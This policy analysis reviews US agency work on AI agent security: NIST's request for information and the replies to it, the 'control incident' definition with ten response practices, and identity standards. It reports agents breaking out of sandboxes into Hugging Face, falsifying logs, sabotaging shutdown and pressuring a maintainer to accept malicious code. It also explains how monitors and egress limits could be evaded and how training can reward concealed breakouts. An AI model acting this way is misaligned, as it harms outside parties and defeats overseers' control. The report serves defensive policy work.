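The main practical advantage is that existing controls often work regardless of why the agent acted. A $200 limit on the card would have stopped the weekend's losses whether the agent had a misaligned objective or had forgotten to shut the servers down. This matters because motives are hard to identify. At OpenAI, two groups of investigators with access to the agents' reasoning still disagreed about the agents' main goal.

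Anthropic (2026), whose Claude models power many agents, made a related argument in its reply. It described an agent as four layers: the model, its tools, the harness (or scaffold) and the environment it runs in. Most security testing concentrates on the model, but the harness and the environment largely determine how much damage a failure can do. For example, a mistake that may only destroy a temporary folder in a closed sandbox may seriously harm a company if the model has the company's passwords.

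Security harms can also be counted. An auditor can list the files an agent opened and the settings it changed and compare both with its permissions, but has no comparable record of what an operator would have wanted.

The rented-server case is consistent with all of this, since a spending limit is an ordinary security measure. But a company that looks only for threats to its data and systems may never think to set one.

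### The case against

Anthropic made the strongest case that the existing definitions are too narrow. As it reads them, NIST's guide to incident response and the federal information security law behind it cover events that jeopardise confidentiality, integrity or availability "without lawful authority". A working agent that uses its permissions in an unwanted way may meet neither condition, and Anthropic gave three examples.

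In the first, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only what this person sent last month, but the agent deletes everything that fits either description. Suppose the mailbox received 1,000 messages last month, and the person has sent 200 in total, 10 of them last month. The user wanted to lose 10 messages and has lost:

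1,000 + 200 − 10 = 1,190

In the second example, an agent without access to email sends a message by writing it in a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent without access to the personnel system works out salaries from budgets, job offers and public information, all of which it is allowed to read.

Deleting 1,180 messages that the user wanted to keep damages data in any ordinary sense, so the argument in that example depends on whether the agent was authorized to delete them. The salary example is better because the agent opened only permitted files and still learned what the company meant to keep from it. An agent could gain access to a system in the same way, by combining several pieces of information that are each harmless.

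Anthropic found the gap in five NIST publications. The taxonomy of attacks on AI leaves out failures caused by design flaws, and a footnote in the guide to misuse excludes accidental harm. The guide to secure development stops before deployment. All seven examples of incidents in the incident-response guide begin with "an attacker". An April 2024 draft of NIST's profile of generative AI listed misalignment and badly specified goals, but NIST dropped them from the final version that July.

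Anthropic acknowledged that each exclusion makes sense in its own document, but together the exclusions leave nobody responsible for the agent itself. The company wanted a shared vocabulary for comparing failures across systems and did not ask for a precise test. It doubted that a definition could settle in advance what counts as a failure, since that depends on the user's intent and on what happens afterwards.

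Anthropic sells agents and argued elsewhere in its reply against prescriptive technical rules, so its views on regulation deserve some caution. But it gains little by claiming that working agents can do harm that no definition covers. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of the replies for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that Microsoft made the same complaint about the incident definitions.

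### Agents that are merely unreliable

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". Its example is an airline's customer-service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. The agent has no improper goal, but the airline can't say what its refund policy is.

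They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in over 500 benchmark runs and judged them on four qualities:

- consistency, meaning that the agent behaves similarly when it repeats a task
- robustness to changes such as rewording an instruction
- predictability, meaning that the agent can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety, which covers how often it breaks set limits and how much harm follows

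Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task.

The researchers thought that an agent used in critical infrastructure would probably need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would then fail between once a day and once every hundred days. At a 90% success rate, it would fail 100 times a day. That might be acceptable for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but not for an agent that issues refunds on its own.

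One of the consistency measures compares the computing costs of repeated runs, which could help detect resource acquisition. A run in which the agent obtained twenty extra servers should stand out, provided the tester counts costs outside the sandbox.

The protocol is less suited to rare behaviour, because it repeats each task only five times. If an agent would rent unwanted servers in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in five runs of one task is:

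1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

That is about 5%. A tester would need roughly 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Testing many tasks helps if the behaviour can occur in all of them, but an agent's average reliability is still a poor guide to its worst behaviour.

The Princeton argument is a useful warning against reading a motive into every failure. The agent that left its servers running may just have been careless. But carelessness doesn't explain agents that spend days looking for a way around a scoring system. A test for one of these problems won't necessarily detect the other.

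### Agents that collect access or pay their own way

The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI, was more worried about deliberate behaviour. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, described a "synthetic insider threat", an agent with legitimate access that pursues a misaligned objective by gathering data, credentials and influence through permitted steps, none of which sets off an alarm on its own.

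For example, an agent might receive access to one more folder each week, always for a good reason. After a year it could open 52 folders, although no task had needed more than a few. Mallah recommended that operators treat this accumulation as a warning sign in itself and let permissions expire unless somebody renews them. If each permission lasted four weeks, the agent would have access to about four folders at a time.

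He also proposed that agents should need a person's approval to start more than a set number of further agents, and that operators should keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. He wanted tests to include long periods of covert observation, since a capable agent may behave well when it recognises an ordinary test. For agents in riskier roles, he wanted monitoring systems that can shut an agent down without waiting for a person to decide. The June alert at OpenAI gives this proposal some support, because it did not stop the test. However, such a system will also stop legitimate work when it raises a false alarm, so its value depends on how often it is wrong.

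Mallah relied largely on structured tests, such as one in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. He called such results a baseline for guidance. They show that models can resist control under some conditions, but not how often an agent gradually builds up access in an ordinary company. The Hugging Face investigation later came closer to showing this when it found that most of the attackers it sampled had a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials.

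The reply that dealt most directly with resource acquisition was *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), from three researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They warned of "cyberautonomy", in which an agent persists and operates without any human in charge. At minimum, the agent would have to install itself on outside machines, earn money online to pay for them, improve itself, evade attempts to shut it down and copy itself to other hardware. They judged that these abilities were "not far off" and asked CAISI to determine at what level they become dangerous.

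The government can measure the capabilities on their list, whereas the phrase "misaligned objectives" gives it nothing to measure. But an agent that can earn money and rent a server won't necessarily do so unasked. They argued that alignment failures can turn an agent against its operator "absent any outside influence", and cited laboratory studies in which models deceived their overseers. They did not estimate how often an agent would have both such a motive and all the abilities on their list.

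Hayum and colleagues also proposed attaching an "agent intention statement" to every deployment, so that others can compare what the agent does with what it is for. They expected sudden requests for resources, or computing use that doesn't fit the agent's purpose, to reveal when an agent goes wrong. If the statement for the Friday calculation had said "improve the code, spend at most $50", renting the servers would have been an obvious departure from it. The method works less well for open-ended tasks, for which a truthful statement may be too vague to rule anything out. Hayum and colleagues also conceded that agents built to evade detection could learn to imitate normal use.

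### Hijacking and the call to extend existing standards

Most of the industry was more concerned about attacks by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a non-profit supported by leading AI developers, listed "rogue action" first among four concerns and defined it as unintended, harmful or policy-violating behaviour. This definition could cover misaligned objectives, but the forum did not mention them and named prompt injection as a core driver. It did note that agents can behave unpredictably and in ways nobody programmed, and recommended work on their reliability in high-stakes uses.

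There are good reasons to put hijacking first. Researchers can measure it by planting hostile commands and counting how often the agent obeys, and the results are bad. Hayum and colleagues cited a study in which attackers who adapted to their target succeeded over 90% of the time against 12 defences whose designers had originally reported attack success rates close to zero.

Because of these results, many respondents wanted at least one control outside the model, with fixed rules that the model can't bypass. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute this view to the Frontier Model Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike, among others. Examples of such controls are a card limit and a list of approved websites. They work equally well whether an agent has been hijacked or makes a bad decision by itself, so guidance about hijacking will often help with uncompromised models too.

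Tests that use hostile commands don't easily carry over to unintended resource acquisition. An agent that ignores every hostile command may still rent servers when its deadline approaches, and a tester who only plants such commands will not detect this.

According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, respondents most often said that NIST should extend its existing standards instead of writing separate ones for agents. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view. In practice, NIST would write an overlay, a selection of controls from its general security catalogue with instructions for applying them to agents. Channel Dive quotes TechNet, an industry group, as saying that aligning with existing frameworks would help companies deploy agents securely and at scale.

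The Future of Life Institute also wanted extensions to existing standards, so the disagreement is about what the extensions should contain. An overlay can include instructions to restrict an agent's network access and review its permissions. It won't help much with Anthropic's salary example unless NIST also adds a way to describe harm by an agent that stays within those permissions.

Wallsten and Oh Lam also objected that even a voluntary standard can become a barrier to competitors if it is built around one company's design, a problem most respondents had ignored. They saw the clearest danger in agent identity, where several companies were promoting their own systems as the foundation. Agent identity was also the subject of a separate NIST concept paper in February 2026.

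### The official summary

NIST (2026) counted over 500 responses to the request, of which Wallsten and Oh Lam considered just over 80 substantive. CAISI published its own account in May as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*. In it, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that security worries hold back their adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to promote standards, help organisations share information and offer guidance on putting controls into practice.

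The abstract of the summary mentions neither hijacking nor misaligned objectives. Its points of agreement cover both, so they do not show how respondents weighed one against the other. Wallsten and Oh Lam, however, call indirect prompt injection the consensus choice for the greatest threat, and none of their ten main findings is about misaligned objectives. The closest is a remark in the tenth that Anthropic and Microsoft found the incident definitions unsuitable for cases where an authorised agent causes harm. The Princeton researchers had predicted in their own reply that hijacking would receive more attention than misaligned objectives. This imbalance probably reflects the wording of the questions as well as respondents' priorities. All the respondents were writing four months before the attack on Hugging Face.

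NIST planned to use the responses in an AI agent overlay of its security catalogue. The separate October guidance on control incidents, which covers agents that act without instructions, addressed the complaint about incident definitions.

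## The US agencies' definition of a control incident and their ten practices

Anthropic had told NIST that a working agent could do harm that no federal definition covered. On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined much of that harm as a new type of event, the "SI control incident", and published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling it. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face three months earlier fit that description.

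### The parts of the definition

A control incident happens when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. These limits can be "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures".

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. An instruction to do something similar doesn't make the action instructed. OpenAI told its agents to hack, but only through one named flaw in one program, so nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. The definition is less clear about an agent that follows another agent's orders. OpenAI's agents assigned each other work, so an agent that accepted an assignment had an instruction from another agent, not from its operator or an outside attacker. Since the agencies allow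 for several agents in one incident, the sensible reading is to treat the group as one source and ask whether anyone outside it directed the attack.

Explicit limits include written rules and blocked network connections, while implicit limits are those the operator took for granted. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 that show why the agencies included both. The institute gave agents a hacking exercise and deliberately left them connected to the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The connection allowed the agent to contact the maintainer, so a definition limited to broken technical controls would miss this case. The institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs, or about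 8%. The testers had switched off some safeguards, so this is not a failure rate for commercial products.

Implicit limits are again a problem because operators rarely write down in advance what they would refuse. After an embarrassing event, a company could claim either that it had meant to forbid the action or that it had not. The agencies recommend giving agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and restrictions, which also leaves less to argue about afterwards.

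The definition covers oversight as well as scope, so an agent can cause a control incident without leaving its sandbox. For example, some of OpenAI's agents falsified the record of which commands they had run. This would have compromised the operator's ability to see what the agents were doing even if they had touched no outside system.

The agencies do not say how large an action must be to count as significant. They tie severity to what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems, and they list severity scores as future work. Until those scores exist, each organisation sets its own criteria. One company might record the $3,960 weekend server rental as an incident but ignore the same rental at $180, while another might record both. Incident counts from different companies will therefore be hard to compare.

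The agencies' definition of a control incident doesn't require a motive, although the word "rogue" in the title of Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, suggests rebellion. The agencies' examples include an agent that exploits a weakness or misconfiguration "introduced by human error". Anthropic's tests, in which Claude reached real organisations after its instructions wrongly said it had no internet access, could therefore qualify even if Claude believed the targets were part of the exercise. The definition is easier to apply than the phrase "misaligned objectives" in NIST's January request, because an investigator needs to know what the agent was told and what limits it had, but not its ultimate goal.

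A press release by NSA (2026) gives a different definition, in which agents take significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The joint document also covers events that affect no outside party, and refers to the operator's limits, not the user's intent. If a passenger persuades an airline's AI agent to grant a refund that the airline forbids, the agent has done what the user wanted, so the event falls outside NSA's wording, although it may breach the operator's policy. NSA's wording also has no exception for injected commands, which the joint document treats as instructions. An organisation that copies its definition from the press release will therefore count different events from one that uses the joint document.

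### Near-misses

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might come across a working administrator password in a log file and not use it. The operator still learns that the agent had access to the password. The malicious code case was a control incident, not a near-miss, even though the British maintainer refused the code, because the agent had already gone outside its task and a control incident doesn't require harm.

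"Reasonably foreseeable" is a broad standard, especially because the agencies also tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. An operator who expects this could foresee an incident from almost any misconfiguration an agent encounters. Without a threshold, a company running tens of thousands of tests may record so many near-misses that nobody reads them.

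### The agent as the source of the incident

The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which Anthropic had criticised as too narrow, focuses on harm to a target. Earlier federal work on AI incidents did the same. SecurityWeek reported that the relevant incidents in a CISA exercise with more than 50 AI experts were those that endangered an AI system, other systems that depended on it or the information stored on them. Nelson (2026), in the May NIST slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, also listed AI as a victim and as a deceiver that helps an attacker or a defender.

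A control incident originates with the AI system. The same event can also be a cybersecurity incident for whoever it affects, as it was for Hugging Face. The table applies both definitions to several cases.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Yes |
| An agent without access to email sends a message through a calendar invitation | Yes, if significant | Only if it breaches a security or acceptable-use policy, or exposes data |
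| An agent rents 20 servers that its operator would have refused | Yes, if significant | Probably not |
| Hidden text in a web page makes an agent send out customer records | No, because the attacker instructed it | Yes |
| ROME mines cryptocurrency during training | Yes, unless an attacker's instruction caused it | Probably, since it also probed the internal network |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Yes |

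The entry on email reflects the second half of the legal definition, which covers violations of security and acceptable-use policies. A company could therefore already have treated some disobedient agents as security incidents if they broke one of its policies. Anthropic's complaint is stronger for harm that no written policy covered, where the words "explicit or implicit" make a difference. The agencies also name unauthorised financial transactions as a possible control incident outside cybersecurity. This covers the rented servers, which were arguably outside the scope of the January request.

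The victim of an intrusion starts by finding the way in and closing it, while the operator of a runaway agent has to start by examining the agent's instructions and records. The operator also has to check other agents that run on the same model, because they may do the same thing. In July these two investigations started at different companies.

### Preparation: networks, model copies and money

The agencies group the ten practices into five stages. The first two practices cover preparation, and several of the technical controls they include limit what an agent can obtain.

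An operator should, where possible, restrict an agent's network access to an allowlist of approved addresses and route any traffic that has to leave through a monitored gateway. This is safer than blocking a list of forbidden addresses, because the operator would then have to anticipate every dangerous one. An approved address can still lead to others. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but escaped through the internal package store, which they had permission to use.

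The agencies also recommend limits on communication between agents and single-use infrastructure, meaning machines that the operator discards after a run. Both measures would have made the OpenAI message board harder to build. If the operator had given each run its own package store and deleted it afterwards, agents could not have found each other's notes there.

Operators should pay particular attention to any channel through which somebody could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training has produced and that determine how the model behaves. An agent that copied its own weights to a rented machine could keep working after the operator shut down the original. A gateway can help here because the files are large. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the operator lets no more than 5 gigabytes out per day, copying it would take:

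1,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per day = 200 days

The limit does nothing about a copy that stays inside the company, so the agencies also warn about unmonitored inference, which means running a model where nobody records its inputs and outputs. An agent might find a forgotten internal connection to the same model and do its planning there, so the reasoning in its own transcript would look harmless. It would also gain computing power that the operator never assigned to the task.

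None of the ten technical controls under the first practice mentions payments, although unauthorised transactions are among the examples of control incidents. To apply the controls to payments, an operator would have to treat a payment card as a tool under the rule of least privilege and set a spending limit on it. Stating the same limit in the agent's instructions would make a breach easier to recognise.

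The agencies say people and AI systems should try to defeat the controls before agents start work. They would use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions by those systems could not harm critical systems, because an agent that attacks a sandbox may succeed. The second practice covers drills, severity scores, outside auditors and a way for third parties to report incidents. The Vanguard USA adds that organisations should start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

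### Detection and response

The third practice is to define each agent's boundaries and watch for departures from them at the model, harness, host machine and network layers. According to The National Law Review, this monitoring covers the agent's reasoning and outputs as well as its actions. Operators should also place decoys, called "canaries", in the environment to reveal when an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. A canary might be a fake password in a folder that no task requires.

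Decoys are useful because ordinary monitors produce false alarms. Suppose agents break out in 5 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor that reads the transcripts catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 105 alarms, of which:

5 ÷ 105 ≈ 4.8%

are real. Staff who have checked twenty harmless alarms may not look closely at the next one. An attempt to log in with the fake password deserves more attention, because an agent that keeps to its task has no reason to use it. The method has the obvious limit that an agent can break out without touching a decoy.

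The fourth practice protects the monitors. Agents should have no access to monitoring processes or logs, and operators should treat the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on it. This matters when the monitor is another language model, because an agent could include a command for the monitor in its output.

The fifth practice calls on the operator to preserve evidence if something goes wrong. The National Law Review lists model weights, intermediate versions from training, environments, network logs and actions that the system rejected. Rejected actions help to show whether an agent reached a forbidden area by accident or tried repeatedly to get there. People should verify the key facts, and models from another family should cross-check them. The Hugging Face inquiry shows why, since it relied largely on a model that had taken part in the attack.

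Under the sixth practice, operators automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. They also revoke any credentials that the agents accessed and rebuild compromised environments. A password that an agent has found still works after the agent is stopped, and the agent may have passed it on, as one did with the Hugging Face credentials in July. Revoking the password disables every copy at once, but only the account's owner can do this, so if the credentials belong to another company, the operator has to tell that company quickly. The Vanguard USA reports that the shutdown policy should also cover monitor outages and tampering, so that an agent cannot gain time by disabling its monitor.

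### Restarting without teaching the model to hide

The seventh practice covers recovery. Before restarting its agents, an operator rebuilds the system from verified copies, fixes the flaws that the agents exploited, and confirms that monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. The National Law Review lists replaying the incident as one way to check that the new controls would have caught it. The operator also records the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

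When an incident happens during training, the model may learn from the developer's response, which is a problem ordinary software doesn't have. The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect next time.

A small calculation shows how a reasonable response can go wrong. Suppose honest work solves a task 20% of the time and earns a score of 1, for an average of 0.2. Breaking out of the sandbox always produces the answer. The developer therefore gives a score of −1 to every run in which the monitor detects a breakout. If the monitor detects 80% of careless breakouts but only 10% of concealed ones, the average scores are:

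careless breakout: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

concealed breakout: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

Training reinforces whatever behavior scores best, which is now breaking out and concealing it. The number of detected breakouts on the developer's charts would fall, and the model would appear to have improved.

The developer could avoid this by closing the route, so that breaking out no longer produces an answer, and by using the monitor for investigation instead of scoring. Honest work would then have the highest average score. The developer may also have to return to a version of the model from before it earned rewards for breaking out, and lose some of the training. Even then, the repair only removes the benefit of one route, and the model may still look for another.

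### Reporting

The last three practices concern people outside the company. The operator should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including parties that were not the final target. In July, these parties would have included the customer whose machine at Modal the agents used to attack Hugging Face. The operator should also share timelines and transcripts with those responding to the incident.

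Organisations should then meet their legal reporting duties and voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The National Law Review notes that these reports should focus on what the agent did without approval and why. A report that only lists the compromised computers would look like a report of any other hack. Finally, where appropriate, organisations should inform the public as early as feasible.

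### What critics find missing

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* His objections deserve an answer, even though Mitiga sells services for detecting and investigating attacks on cloud systems and so would profit if companies adopted some of his recommendations.

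He calls the exclusion of injected commands a blind spot. The cause of an incident is often unknown at first and may stay unknown, as ROME shows. ROME's mining was not a control incident if it began with a hidden instruction in a training file, but its developers had to stop the same traffic either way. Eurasia Review suggests the best defence of the exclusion, which is that different causes may require different investigations. The victim of an injected command has to find the attacker and the poisoned text, while an operator whose agent acted alone has to examine the model and its training. Counting both as control incidents would also make it impossible to tell from incident reports how often agents go beyond their instructions.

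That defence works for the final classification, but an operator may not know the cause on the first day. Until the cause is known, the operator should follow the practices as if the event were a control incident and reclassify it later if necessary, because shutdown, preservation of evidence and revocation are right in both cases. Some cases will still be mixed. For example, an attacker might tell an agent to fetch one file, and the agent might decide by itself to steal an administrator's password to get it. The agencies say only that injected actions are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room to count the theft separately.

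The Mitiga executive also objects that the agencies wrote for AI laboratories and not for the outsiders whom the laboratories' agents harm. By his account, four companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026, and about half the cases reached an outside party. He puts the likely total at more than 80, but this is his own tally. He adds that an Anthropic model's false tip to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there.

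The agencies do ask operators to notify affected parties and to accept reports from them. Outsiders can also use NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, which Nelson's slides describe as a document for every organisation's response team. A company can lock out an intruder without knowing whether it is a person or an agent, as Hugging Face did in July. The delays are harder to excuse, because an operator can't notify anyone of an incident it hasn't noticed. A victim may also need transcripts that only the operator has to learn what an agent took and where it put it.

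His third complaint is that the four monitoring layers do not include identity. An agent in a company's systems acts through accounts, digital tokens and permissions that other software has granted it. The system that receives a request keeps its own record of which account made the request, and this record is valuable because the agent did not write it. At NIST's May workshop, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, which also sells security services, recommended that organisations catalogue the accounts, keys and delegated permissions of their AI systems before an incident (Saul, 2026).

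This gap matters less in a closed test, because the agent should have few accounts and most of what it does is visible on its host and network. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the agencies also refer to a report on protecting identity tokens. The sixth practice covers revoking credentials. The complaint is much stronger for agents that companies already use, to which the agencies say the practices "may also apply". A company that monitors only the four layers could miss an agent using a legitimate account for an unintended purpose.

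The practices are voluntary, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the most detailed federal cybersecurity guidance for sandboxes in AI testing. The National Law Review says they will probably become the benchmark for reasonable conduct and shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Its lead author belongs to a task force of NIST's AI consortium, so she is not a detached observer, but the White House commitments of September could gain legal weight in the same way. This would happen slowly, and mostly after someone had been harmed. It would also do little about near-misses, which rarely lead to lawsuits and which a company can keep secret to avoid embarrassment.

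The National Law Review warns that the advice to keep transcripts, weights and rejected actions can conflict with privacy rules that require a company to limit the data it holds. It recommends that companies resolve this conflict before an incident.

### NIST's plans and the gaps in monitoring

The practices are part of a larger project. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to build AI into existing incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented this mandate in *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621 and announced the report in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

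Participants doubted that ordinary incident response would work for agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that conventional monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent. Isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to several connected services, so participants discussed containing an agent by withdrawing all its permissions, wherever it is running. AI systems can also respond differently to similar inputs, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce an incident, which makes the original records more important than they are for most software.

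A separate NIST report, NIST AI 800-4, covers the barriers to monitoring AI systems after deployment. The October practices are mostly written for an operator that controls the model, the sandbox and the network. A business that uses another company's agent may control only the accounts it gives the agent, while the vendor holds the transcripts. MeriTalk reported that workshop participants wanted visibility into deployed systems and clear responsibilities between vendors and their customers. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, published by the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Verma (2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities. If so, operators will often begin shutdown and recovery late.

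NIST's main planned change is to SP 800-61, which it first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025. It is considering a two-part version, in which Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Part B would bring the agent that rented twenty servers into the general guide. But the split would again require responders to know an incident's cause, which is still uncertain for ROME's mining. Responders who have just received an alert will need steps that work for both kinds of incident.

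NIST also plans to examine how companies should log AI activity, which could lead to changes in SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. A new community of interest would share lessons from incidents. The consortium's Task Group 8, whose members commented on the October practices, would discuss the monitoring and containment of highly capable agents. Eurasia Review calls for a common form for near-misses that records the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Companies could use it to compare events they had scored differently.

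## Identity and permission standards that limit what an agent can obtain

The agencies' ten practices mostly help an operator notice and stop an agent that has already exceeded its task. Identity and permission standards apply earlier, to the accounts, tokens and payment methods an agent has to use. To rent a server, for example, an agent needs an account it can sign up with and a card or budget it can pay from. Whoever controls these can limit what the agent acquires without knowing its goal.

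### How a system decides what an agent may do

When an agent asks to open a folder, the system that holds the folder must establish who is asking (identification), whether that identity is genuine (authentication), and what that identity may do (authorisation). OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, divides this work between two services. The agent proves its identity to an authorisation server, which issues a token, a small signed file. The token can list what its holder may do, at which service and until when. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the service that holds the folder checks the token before opening the folder.

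Anyone who holds a token can often use it, like a cloakroom ticket. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that people often leave such tokens, and the simpler passwords known as API keys, unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent that reads those files can use any tokens or keys it finds there.

A protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that stays with the rightful holder. Each request needs a fresh signature made with that key, so a copied token is useless without the key. The protection is weaker if the agent runs on the same machine as the key and can make signatures itself.

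Short credential lifetimes also help, although software can do a lot of damage before even a one-hour token expires. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's production systems the day after one of them found working credentials, so a token valid for one hour would have expired before they got in.

### NIST's standards initiative and its questions

In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation. ExecutiveGov lists three priorities for the initiative: industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative imposes no requirements. Companies could contribute by responding to the January request for information or to a separate concept paper on identity.

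*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. It came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products and documents how it built them. The paper suggested three settings, all inside organisations: office assistants, security analysis and software development. It left agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

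The paper is a draft and consists largely of questions. These include whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, how an agent could prove its authority to act, and how to tie its actions to a human's approval. Another is how to apply least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable".

Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user is allowed to see the combined answer. This is relevant to Anthropic's salary example, in which an agent works out salaries from documents it is allowed to read. An ordinary access check covers one file at a time, so it would approve every step.

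The paper has a separate group of questions on prompt injection, but no such group on agents that seek extra access unasked. NIST came closer to this case in the August post, which warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit vulnerabilities or find "orphaned credentials", meaning working passwords or keys that nobody manages any more. Tight limits on an agent's own account do little if it can use somebody else's, so an organisation has to keep track of all its credentials, including those it never meant an agent to use.

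### The ten design tenets

The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, and these helped to shape ten principles that NIST published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The tenets are a starting blueprint for both business and consumer systems. Biometric Update summarises their combined demands roughly as follows:

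- an agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for
- its actions can be traced to whoever launched it
- its access is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke
- its permissions are separate from what it decides to try
- humans step in when the stakes rise
- a tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, shows what it did

Many agents today lack a separate identity because people give them their own passwords. If Alice's agent logs in as Alice and buys a server, the record shows Alice as the buyer, and nobody can tell whether she or the agent bought it. The agent also gets all of Alice's permissions. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, rejected this practice at a Washington conference in October. "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits,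 Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

The alternative is delegation, in which Alice keeps her account and grants the agent a few of her rights for a limited time. The agent may pass some of these on to a helper agent, and the rights should shrink, or at least not grow, at each step. For money, this rule isn't enough. Suppose Alice's agent may spend $200 and starts ten helpers, each with the same limit:

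10 helpers × $200 = $2,000

Although no helper has more authority than the agent that started it, the helpers together can spend ten times what Alice intended. To prevent this, the payment service has to charge all their spending to one budget, which requires tracing every helper back to Alice's original grant.

When permission is separate from the model's decisions, other software approves or refuses each request according to fixed rules. A language model may make an exception because an attacker persuades it to or because it reasons that the task justifies one, but a rule that compares a price with a limit gives the same answer however good the argument is. At the October conference, Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommended placing controls outside the agent and the model, saying, "You can't expect the model to protect itself."

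This separation also helps defend against a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, a seller's web page might contain a hidden instruction for a purchasing agent to send over the customer list. Biometric Update notes that stopping such attacks takes several tenets in combination. Here, the agent's token should cover only the purchase, and the customer database should check the token before releasing any names.

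The demand for human involvement is the hardest to apply well. An operator with 20 agents that each ask for approval 15 times a day, at one minute per request, needs:

20 agents × 15 requests × 1 minute = 300 minutes

A person who has to spend five hours a day reading requests will probably stop reading them carefully long before the end. NIST calls this consent fatigue and compares it with a known attack on login systems, in which intruders send so many prompts that the victim eventually taps "approve". At the October conference, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection wanted a human always in the loop, while Rojas doubted that agencies had the staff for it. The tenets favour a compromise in which people decide only when the stakes are high. Someone must still define high stakes in advance, and an agent can spend a large amount through many small purchases. NIST also mentions "flight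 plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions at the start.

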